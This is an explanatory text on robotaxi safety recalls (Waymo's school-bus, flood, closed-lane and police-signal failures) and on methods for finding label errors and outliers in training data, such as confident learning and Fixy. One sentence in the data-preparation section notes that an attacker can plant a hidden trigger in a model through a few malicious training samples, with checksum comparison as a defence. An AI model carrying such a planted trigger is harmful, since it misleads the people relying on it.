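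In a later incident, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped in Austin for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

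On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether Waymo's earlier fix for school bus violations was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the agency found most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

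The finding shows that the problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If, for example, 40 incidents had occurred in the two months before the fix and 60 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly average would have fallen from 20 to six. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change without the incident dates and total. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so the shares due to perception, planning and remote staff are unknown.

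### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In April 2026, on a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed down before driving into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop". Waymo had no finished software remedy when it filed the recall. It used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) to make them less likely to encounter floodwater.

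The closed-lane cases are harder to diagnose. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. The company says the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests a perception failure. But the authorities had planned these closures, so correct map data could have kept the cars away even if their cameras missed the signs.

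On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. In its filing, Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning error) "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone (a perception error). The filing does not establish whether planning, perception or both failed in any of the seven cars.

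The remedy addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave those zones more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). From 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, as quoted by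 Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy. The cause is again unclear from the description. A car could stay in the lane because it never recognised the closure, or because it recognised it too late to leave safely.

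### Police signals, roadblocks and smoke

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day because its cars might not stay stopped after obeying a signal to stop at intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the order still applied.

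The car recognised the officer and responded correctly at first, so it did not simply fail to understand a gesture. The tracking software may have lost the officer, or the planning software may not have stored the instruction; the published description fits both explanations. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

Another incident involved a "traffic break", in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that officers use it to clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. In early November, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to overtake the police cars during a traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The DMV described the manoeuvre but not its cause. The software may have failed to recognise the police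 cars' lights, or recognised them without inferring that nobody should pass. Waymo's June update had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

Hogan argues that these cases are hard because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. That explanation fits hand signals and roadblocks, whose meaning depends on who is giving an order and why. It fits the freeway closures less well, because most of them were marked with ordinary signs and cones.

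Smoke may be an anomaly of both kinds, because it can corrupt sensor data, as fog does, and can also be a sign of a fire that the car should stay away from. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued the recall in July 2026, shortly after NHTSA had called on the industry to improve how driverless cars respond in emergencies. Clearer sensor data would help with the first problem, but a car could see well through the smoke and still drive up to the fire. "Confused" could describe either problem, so the recall provides little evidence about whether perception or planning is weaker.

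### How do robotaxis compare with human drivers?

None of these cases shows how often robotaxis crash. Researchers measure that by dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven, and they compare the rate with that of human drivers in similar places.

Waymo has published the most data. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at the company analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on whether the police recorded a crash.

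More recent company figures are similar. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports Waymo's claim of 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries over more than 170 million miles, a reduction of about 92%. Rivers cites a later claim of 95%.

Waymo produced or took part in all of these comparisons, but the differences are too large for small errors in the human benchmark to explain. The evidence is strong that its cars cause far fewer injuries per mile in the conditions where they have mostly driven. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the US rate of roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have only about two deaths in 170 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The 2025 paper covered only surface streets, so its results do not apply to the freeway closures.

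Cars with a serious defect can also have a low crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus passings in its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents in its November 2026 recall, so these incidents do not appear in crash statistics. They are still dangerous, because a child may step out from behind the bus or a worker may be standing in the lane. Measuring that risk requires knowing how many stopped buses and closed lanes the cars encountered, how often they responded wrongly, and how often human drivers do the same.

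### Where the chain broke

The table compares the Cruise and Waymo recalls. The vehicle counts come from the recall documents and include every vehicle with the affected software, not only those that malfunctioned. Press reports sometimes confuse the counts. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the June figure, 3,871 vehicles, for November 2026.

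| Recall | Vehicles | What the system had registered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, post-crash manoeuvre (November 2023) | 950 | A collision | It took the collision for a side impact and pulled over |
| Waymo, towed pickup (February 2024) | 444 | The pickup | It predicted the wrong path |
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | The stopped bus | It drove on to make room |
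| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | The water | It slowed but did not stop |
| Waymo, construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Unclear | It missed the zone, gave it too little priority, or both |
| Waymo, closed lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Unclear | It entered the lane and kept driving |
| Waymo, hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | The officer's signal | It did not stay stopped |

In five of the seven recalls, the system detected the unusual object or event but misinterpreted it or chose the wrong response. The same happened in the Uber crash, in which the radar detected Herzberg in time. A monitor that only flagged unfamiliar objects would probably have prevented few of these failures, because trucks, school buses and police officers are all familiar, and it was their arrangement, behaviour or instructions that were unusual.

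Perception may fail more often than the seven recalls suggest. Recalls depend on someone noticing a problem, and a missed object may go unnoticed if it happens to stay out of the car's way. The recalls also come from only two companies, both of which use several types of sensor, so cars that rely on cameras alone may fail differently.

The record gives more reason to doubt that a single repair will remove a hazard. After Waymo had updated its entire fleet, its cars again passed school buses and entered closed lanes. In the January school-bus case, a remote worker made the error, which the software update could not correct. Restrictions on where the cars could drive took effect faster. The freeway ban and the flood limits reduced the danger before Waymo had finished a remedy, but also prevented trips that the cars would mostly have completed safely.

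## How is a dataset screened for outliers and errors?

Some of the failures described so far begin in the dataset. A detector learns to ignore objects that annotators left without a box, and wrong labels in a test set can make a poor model score higher than a good one. Engineers therefore search their data for errors and outliers before they train or test a model. They usually start with simple checks on the files, because incorrect timestamps or thousands of duplicate images would distort later statistics. Screening only finds suspicious samples, and engineers must decide separately whether to correct, delete or keep each one.

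### Files, clocks and calibration

A script can open every file and confirm that it is complete, that each label belongs to an existing image and that no numerical field is empty. It can then check whether the values are physically possible. A pedestrian height recorded as 17 metres probably has a misplaced decimal point. Wrong units are harder to find. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 is plausible on either scale. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, warns in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022) that an outside supplier may even use a common word such as "speed" in a different sense.

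Each camera frame also needs a lidar measurement from almost the same moment. If the two are 100 milliseconds apart, a car crossing at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres, so a correct lidar box appears beside the car in the image. A calibration error has a similar effect. If the recorded angle between the sensors is wrong by half a degree, a point 50 metres away shifts by 44 centimetres. Engineers can distinguish the two faults by drawing the lidar points onto images taken while the recording car stood still. A timing error then displaces only moving objects, while a calibration error also displaces poles and parked cars.

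Software that prepares the data can add errors. If it replaces a moving car's missing speed with zero, the record passes every range check but describes the car as parked. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore asks developers to show that their preparation software introduces no errors, and to keep the raw data so that they can repeat the preparation. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger in a model by adding a few malicious samples to its training data. Comparing the data's checksums with the supplier's may reveal this.

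### Duplicates and leakage

Exact copies of a file are easy to find because they have the same checksum. Near-copies are more common in driving data, where successive frames show almost the same scene. Having near-copies in both the training and the test set is called leakage.

The usual remedy is to put all the images from one drive or place in the same split, as Dario and colleagues did with runway images from the LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) dataset. The dataset has nearly 300 usable training images per runway, and the test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Engineers can then find the most similar training image for each test image and inspect the closest pairs.

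Splitting by runway does not remove every similarity between the training and test images. In this experiment, all were synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, so the test could not show whether the detector depended on that program's rendering style. LARD also contains real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained their model only on synthetic images.

### Do the data match the operating conditions?

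Metadata, the information stored with each sample, can show whether that sample belongs to the operational design domain (ODD). LARD records the aircraft's position and orientation for every image. Dario and colleagues compared these values with the limits for a normal landing approach.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
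| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 met these limits. The other 4,344 showed runways from positions or angles outside the planned approach. They were not necessarily faulty, and checks of individual files would not have found them.

LARD's metadata include an estimated time of day but nothing about weather or lighting, so this check could not cover the ODD's other conditions, such as clear daylight. Since 64% of the images passed, at most 64% meet every condition.

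Measurements of the images can partly replace missing metadata. Dario and colleagues computed each training image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edge detail, then found the extremes of each distribution. They did this to build a run-time monitor, but the same extremes are a sensible place to look for night scenes or blurred frames in the dataset. The extremes do not show how many images are faulty, because a cut-off at the most extreme 1% selects 1% of any dataset, even a clean one.

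A dataset can also lie entirely inside the ODD yet leave much of it uncovered. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, look for such gaps with k-projection coverage, which they applied to stop signs and railway tracks. It measures whether the data include every combination of values for any k attributes, such as weather and lighting. With ten attributes of three values each, there are 59,049 complete combinations but only 405 pairs, so checking pairs (k = 2) is far more practical, but it can miss gaps that involve three or more attributes. For example, a dataset might show children at night, children in rain and rain at night, yet contain no child on a rainy night.

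Sahu and Carlan warn that the measure can produce requests for implausible scenes, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so people have to filter them. It also works only for recorded attributes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that engineers still need better tools for specifying and collecting the data a component requires.

### Searching for unusual samples

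The checks so far compare data with known limits. Statistical methods instead look for samples that differ from the rest, and nobody has to specify beforehand how they might differ.

One way to find outliers is to measure how far each sample is from its nearest neighbours. For images, engineers measure the distance between feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes internally for each image, because similar scenes usually have similar vectors. Distances between raw pixels are of little use, since shifting an image slightly changes almost every pixel. If most images lie about 0.4 from their fifth-nearest neighbour and one lies 1.4 away, that image is worth checking.

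The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests searching for outliers class by class. A motorcycle labelled "pedestrian" may have many close neighbours in the whole dataset, all of them motorcycles, but it will be far from the other samples labelled "pedestrian". The method is less reliable for repeated errors. If annotators gave 20 similar motorcycles the same wrong label, each has close neighbours within the wrong class.

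An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of distances. It picks a feature at random, splits the samples at a random value of that feature, and repeats this until each sample is alone. Unusual samples tend to need fewer cuts. Suppose four pedestrian boxes are 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 17 metres tall. A random first cut between 1.6 and 17 will separate the tallest box from the others 99% of the time. The algorithm averages over many such sequences of cuts and computes a score:

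s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

Here h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate sample x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical sample among n. With 256 samples, c(n) is about 10.2, so a sample scores about 0.5 if it needs ten cuts and 0.76 if it needs four. The method works better on a few meaningful measurements, such as box size and speed, than on thousands of pixels that mean little individually.

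Neither method requires the correct label. Ranking by loss uses the given label directly. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the given label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Wrong labels tend to have high losses because a network usually learns patterns shared by many samples before it memorises exceptions. After long training, the network may have memorised the errors too, so engineers compute the losses early in training or on samples held back from it.

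Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) proved in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* that random label errors have a higher loss than correct labels if the model has learned the data well enough. Suppose 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. A model that has learned these proportions assigns a probability of 80% to the correct label and about 2.2% to each wrong one, giving losses of 0.22 and 3.8. But if annotators label 60% of vans as cars, the model will learn to assign "car" a higher probability than "van" when shown a van, and the correct labels will have the higher loss.

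A correctly labelled but rare sample can also have a high loss or a large distance. An overturned truck may score as high as a car labelled "tree", so a person still has to check the flagged samples.

### Confident learning step by step

Ranking samples by loss does not show where the errors end and the merely difficult samples begin. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) addresses this with a method that estimates how many labels are wrong, using only the given labels and a classifier's probabilities for each sample. The free software cleanlab implements the method.

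The classifier must not have trained on the samples it is scoring, since it could have memorised their labels. Engineers can divide the data into five parts, train on four and compute probabilities for the fifth, then repeat this for each of the other parts. Suppose the results for eight images are as follows.

| Image | Given label | Probability of "pedestrian" | Probability of "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|
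| A | Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | Pedestrian | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| E | Cyclist | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| F | Cyclist | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| G | Cyclist | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| H | Cyclist | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first step sets the threshold for each class to the average probability of that class among the images labelled with it. For "pedestrian" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70, and for "cyclist" it is 0.60. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another.

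The second step counts each image under the class whose threshold it reaches. If an image reaches several thresholds, it is counted under whichever of those classes has the highest probability. Image D is labeled "pedestrian" but clearly passes the threshold for "cyclist". Image H reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted.

| Given label | Probably a pedestrian | Probably a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
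| Pedestrian | 3 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 3 |

Northcutt and colleagues call this table the confident joint. The third step scales each row so that it sums to the number of images with that label, which changes the second row to 0 and 4. One label in eight now lies off the diagonal, so the estimated error rate is 12.5%.

The last step ranks the images. One common score is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. It is −0.80 for D, −0.20 for H and positive for the rest. The estimated number of errors is one, so the method flags only D, which has the lowest score. A simpler rule that flagged every image with a higher probability for another class than for its label would also have flagged H, even though the model gave H a lower probability of being a pedestrian than it usually gives pedestrians.

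The table can also expose a badly designed list of classes. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles had the broader label "projectile". They also found two separate classes for the same kind of swimsuit. Relabelling individual images would not solve these problems, because the classes overlap.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. This is doubtful for road scenes, where annotators are more likely to mislabel a distant cyclist at dusk than a nearby one at noon. Even for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged did not match well with those people recognised.

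### Error rates in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to search ten popular datasets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. Each flagged sample they checked went to five reviewers, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three reviewers agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%. The table shows four of the image datasets.

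| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These rates are lower limits, because nobody reviewed the samples that the method had not flagged. The flags were least reliable in the cleanest datasets. Reviewers confirmed 15% of them in MNIST and 54% in ImageNet. One false alarm was an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. Unusual but correctly labelled images like this may be especially valuable for training.

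For 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, fewer than half, most reviewers accepted the class that the method had suggested as the replacement label. In 597 cases most reviewers saw both the original class and the suggested one, in 293 most saw neither, and in 598 the reviewers reached no majority.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 hardly changed the ranking of models. But on the images that had been mislabelled, the models that agreed best with the original labels did worst on the corrected labels. Larger models had evidently learned some of the annotators' regular mistakes. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images had been six percentage points higher. A developer with a noisier dataset could therefore choose the worse model without noticing.

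### Missing and misplaced boxes

Object-detection data can contain more kinds of error than data labelled only by class, because each object also needs a box. Schubert and colleagues distinguish four errors: a missing box, a box with the wrong class, a badly placed box and a spurious box around background. Missing boxes are the hardest to find because there is no label to check, so someone must search the whole image.

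Their method adapts ranking by loss to a two-stage object detector, which first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them and refines their boxes. The method adds the losses from the two stages, each of which measures how far the predictions differ from the dataset's labels in class and position. A confident detection with no label nearby has a high loss, which suggests a missing box. The method also feeds every labelled box into the second stage, so that a spurious label gets a score even if the detector found nothing there.

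To test this, Schubert and colleagues altered 20% of the labels in clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a driving dataset, with equal numbers of each type of error. The method's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.77 for ranking by the detector's confidence. When the detector had been trained on altered labels, the scores were 0.92 and 0.89. This case is more realistic because engineers looking for label errors rarely have a clean dataset to train on.

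They then looked for real errors by reviewing the 200 highest-ranked proposals in each dataset. KITTI contains road scenes recorded from a car, and Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs like those in COCO.

| Dataset | Errors sought | Proposals with a real error |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | All | 15.5% |
| KITTI | All | 47.5% |
| COCO | All | 24.5% |
| COCO | Missing boxes | 61.0% |
| Pascal VOC | All | 11.5% |
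| Pascal VOC | Missing boxes | 71.5% |
| A company's images of car parts | Missing boxes | 97.0% |

The results for COCO and Pascal VOC improved greatly when the reviewers considered only proposals with no label nearby. Without this restriction, many of the top-ranked proposals were correct labels that the detector had failed to recognise.

In KITTI, 75 of the 96 errors were spurious boxes, often around objects that were still labeled after disappearing behind something like a bus. The same object could appear in several consecutive frames, so there were fewer than 96 separate mistakes. The top 200 included no missing boxes.

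However, KITTI does have missing boxes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. Under their standard rules, they found 228 pedestrians with no box and another 156 whose boxes were badly placed. The earlier search had missed this kind of error because spurious boxes ranked higher, so a list of top-ranked errors is a poor guide to which errors are most common.

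Penquitt and colleagues also measured how many of the errors automated searches could find. Of 330 missing or misplaced pedestrian boxes, one detector's predictions covered 260 (79%) and another's covered 186 (56%). When they also counted smaller objects, the searches missed up to 66% of the errors. These methods can only flag objects that the detector proposes, and detectors often have difficulty with the same small or half-hidden pedestrians that annotators overlook.

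### Labels that are inconsistent over time

Driving data usually come as sequences, which provide further evidence about the labels. A real car does not vanish for one frame or double in size. Engineers can write such rules by hand, but must then decide how serious each violation is.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that learns what is normal from existing labels, using the typical volume and speed of each class of object in lidar data. To find objects that annotators missed, Fixy runs a lidar detector over the scene and links overlapping boxes in successive frames into tracks. It discards every track that already contains a human label and ranks the rest by plausibility, since a plausible track without a label is probably a real object.

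Kang and colleagues give the example of an unlabelled truck that the detector found in two successive frames. Its estimated volumes were 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and its speed was 2 metres per second. If the learned distributions give these values scores of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

Dividing by three, the number of measurements, makes it fair to compare long and short tracks. A false detection whose box changed size from frame to frame would include improbable values and so score lower.

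Researchers tested Fixy on data that commercial companies had already labelled and checked. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, they found missing labels in 32 of 46 scenes. On average, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked proposals in these scenes were real errors, compared with at most 39% for hand-written rules. In another scene, which the researchers searched exhaustively, Fixy found 18 of 24 unlabelled objects. One of its finds was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had missed.

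The estimate that Fixy finds 75% of missing objects comes from one 15-second scene, so it is very uncertain. Fixy also depends on its lidar detector to find each object in several frames, and it could rank a real but oddly shaped vehicle too low for anyone to review.

### Can newer models do the reviewing?

All of these methods leave people to decide which flags are genuine. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz (2025) tested whether vision-language models could make that decision. An ordinary detector first marks every place where its predictions disagree with the labels. The vision-language model then receives a cropped image with the box drawn on it and is asked whether the box contains the stated object and fits it well.

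Errors were added to about 30% of the labels in part of KITTI. For each type of error, the table shows the share of cases marked by the detector that the models recognised.

| Model | Wrong class | Misplaced box | Missing box | Spurious box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 96% | 65% | 74% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 57% | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 38% | 14% | 89% | 52% |
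| Llama 3.2 Vision, after extra training | 97% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

Without extra training, most of the models were much better at judging what was in a box than whether the box fitted. These models were current in early 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The extra training used artificial errors of the same four types as the test, so the results in the last row are probably better than they would be on real mistakes.

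A test on unaltered KITTI labels supports this caution. The system flagged 71 labels, of which 39 (55%) were errors, mostly boxes around completely hidden objects. On the altered data, 94% of its flags were correct. Much of the difference arises because errors were rarer in the unaltered labels, so false alarms made up a larger share of the flags.

Deleting flagged labels automatically would be risky. In the altered data, the best model removed 696 of the 758 artificial errors but also 46 labels that Vasa and colleagues had not altered. Some of these may have been genuine errors already present in KITTI. Others were probably correct labels of difficult or ambiguous objects, which a dataset tends to have too few of. Vasa and colleagues recommend that people check the flagged labels. They also note that the system can miss a systematic error, because the predictions of a detector trained on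 the same mistake will match the wrong label.

*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network directly on simulated errors, and covers datasets with pixel-level labels as well as those with boxes. It outperformed earlier methods on both simulated and real errors. But its training still depends on what its developers think mistakes look like. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, for example, spurious boxes came from other images, whereas the spurious boxes they found in KITTI often marked real objects that were no longer visible.

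### Auditing the screen

Reviewing the flagged samples shows the screen's precision, which is the fraction of flags that are correct. To estimate how many errors the screen missed, people must also review a random sample of the data that passed.

Suppose a screen flags 4,000 of 100,000 class labels. Reviewers check 400 of the flags at random and find 240 errors, so the screen's precision is about 60% and the flags contain roughly 2,400 errors. They also check 1,000 of the 96,000 labels that passed and find 20 errors. At that rate of 2%, about 1,920 errors remain, so the screen found about 56% of all errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among passed labels is 1.3% to 3.1%, which means between about 1,250 and 2,950 errors remain. Even if reviewers checked 300 passed labels and found no errors, that result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1%.

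To find missing boxes, reviewers must sample whole images, because a sample of existing labels cannot contain a box that nobody drew. Penquitt and colleagues checked their own corrected labels this way in 200 random images and estimated that about 0.5% of pedestrians still had no box and 0.8% of boxes were duplicates. Rare conditions are also worth sampling separately. If only 2% of the images show night scenes, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, too few to reveal a problem.

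The reviewers' answers also need checking. Penquitt and colleagues compared two relabelling procedures. In the shorter one, 11 people answered whether a box contained a pedestrian, which took 38 seconds of work per box. The longer one broke the question into simpler parts and collected an average of 48 answers per box, which took 125 seconds. The shorter procedure introduced several hundred new errors, and low-quality relabelling did more harm than good overall. With only 11 answers, a few careless or unlucky ones can change the result for an ambiguous box.

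Reviewers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error. In the same 1,497 images, Penquitt and colleagues counted between 42 and 683 pedestrians without a box, depending on the minimum size, how sure the annotators had to be, and whether they included regions that KITTI's creators had marked "don't care". The count of 42 includes only large, clearly recognisable people in the regions that KITTI's creators meant to label. A developer whose car must react to distant pedestrians would need a stricter rule and would find far more errors in the same data.

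## Which outliers should stay in the training data?

A screen that ranks samples by loss can flag both mislabelled images and rare but correctly labelled ones, because both can have high loss. In an invented dataset of 100,000 pedestrian images, 1,000 have wrong labels and 300 others show wheelchair users. An engineer deletes the 2,000 images with the highest loss. This removes 800 of the mislabelled images and 150 of the images of wheelchair users, along with 1,050 ordinary images.

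The screen cuts the share of wrong labels from 1% to 0.2%, but it also deletes half of the images of wheelchair users, compared with only about 1% of the ordinary images. The model's overall detection rate would hardly show the harm. If its rate for wheelchair users dropped from 90% to 70%, the overall rate would fall by just 0.06 percentage points.

### Why loss and distance cannot tell them apart

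A high loss can mean that the label is wrong, or that the training data has too few similar images for the model to learn the right label. If the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.05 for both a cyclist mislabeled as a pedestrian and a wheelchair user correctly labeled as one, both images have a loss of 3.0.

An image's distance from the others is just as ambiguous. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the images' feature vectors and treats outlying images as probably mislabelled. But a correctly labelled image of a wheelchair user may also lie far from images of people walking.

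D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tested whether a model's probabilities can separate mislabelled images from atypical ones. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images had shuffled labels and another 20% were atypical. With ordinary training, the two groups' probabilities overlapped more and more, and by the end, ranking images by probability could not distinguish the groups. The team then gave the model flipped and cropped versions of whichever 20% of images had the lowest probabilities. The model gradually learned the atypical images, while the mislabelled ones stayed near the bottom of the ranking. This is promising, but randomly shuffled labels are easier to detect than a mistake that annotators make regularly.

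Screening can also remove a disproportionate share of samples from some classes. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested four error detectors on 19 datasets of text and tables. The detectors removed samples from small classes faster than samples from other classes, because models tend to be underconfident about classes they have rarely seen. Calibration, which adjusts confidence values to match how often the model is right, removed this imbalance and started to help with only a few dozen samples. However, it would not necessarily stop detectors from removing examples of wheelchair users, because most datasets include them in the class "pedestrian".

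### The argument for removing outliers

Hodge and colleagues ask that training data be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced. They use "relevant" to mean that the data contain no out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. A monitor learns what is normal from these data, so if they include anomalies, it may later accept similar ones.

The best evidence for clean training data concerns wrong labels. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 image classifiers on clean and mislabelled data and applied 20 anomaly detectors to each. When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%. The best AUROC for softmax confidence was 0.91 with clean labels, 0.85 with 9% wrong and 0.82 with 40% wrong, compared with 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86 for a detector that measured the distance to the nearest training images.

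Part of this decline comes from how the test counts errors. It counts rejecting a misclassified ordinary image as a false alarm, although a safety monitor should reject such an image. Classifiers trained on wrong labels misclassify more ordinary images, and softmax confidence was typically no better than guessing at separating these misclassified images from OOD ones.

More importantly, all the mislabelled images belonged to classes that the classifier knew. The experiment did not add unfamiliar objects to the training data or remove rare ones, so it supports correcting labels but is little evidence for or against deleting images of wheelchair users. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend random label noise as a worst-case test for detectors. Hodge and colleagues describe this as advice to add noise to the training data, without mentioning that its purpose is evaluation. A developer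 who added label noise to a finished product's training data would probably make its monitor worse.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that removing suspected label errors can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data do good. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) studied two popular scores meant to identify the most valuable training samples. When they corrupted many of the labels, the mislabelled samples tended to receive the highest scores, and keeping only high-scoring samples made accuracy collapse. Accuracy initially improved when they removed the highest-scoring samples first. Keeping every difficult sample is therefore also a poor rule, although the experiments did not measure accuracy on rare groups.

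### The argument for keeping rare samples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to keep outliers. The paper treats each class as a long-tailed mixture of subpopulations, in which a few are common and most are rare. A large dataset will contain some of these subpopulations only once. Suppose one image in a dataset of 100,000 pedestrian images shows a person on a handcycle. Learning from this example will help with others if about one pedestrian image in 100,000 shows a handcycle, but it will hardly matter if the true rate is one in a billion. A single image isn't enough to determine which is the case, so a model that ignores all such examples will also miss the useful ones.

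Feldman calculates the cost of ignoring them:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off samples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

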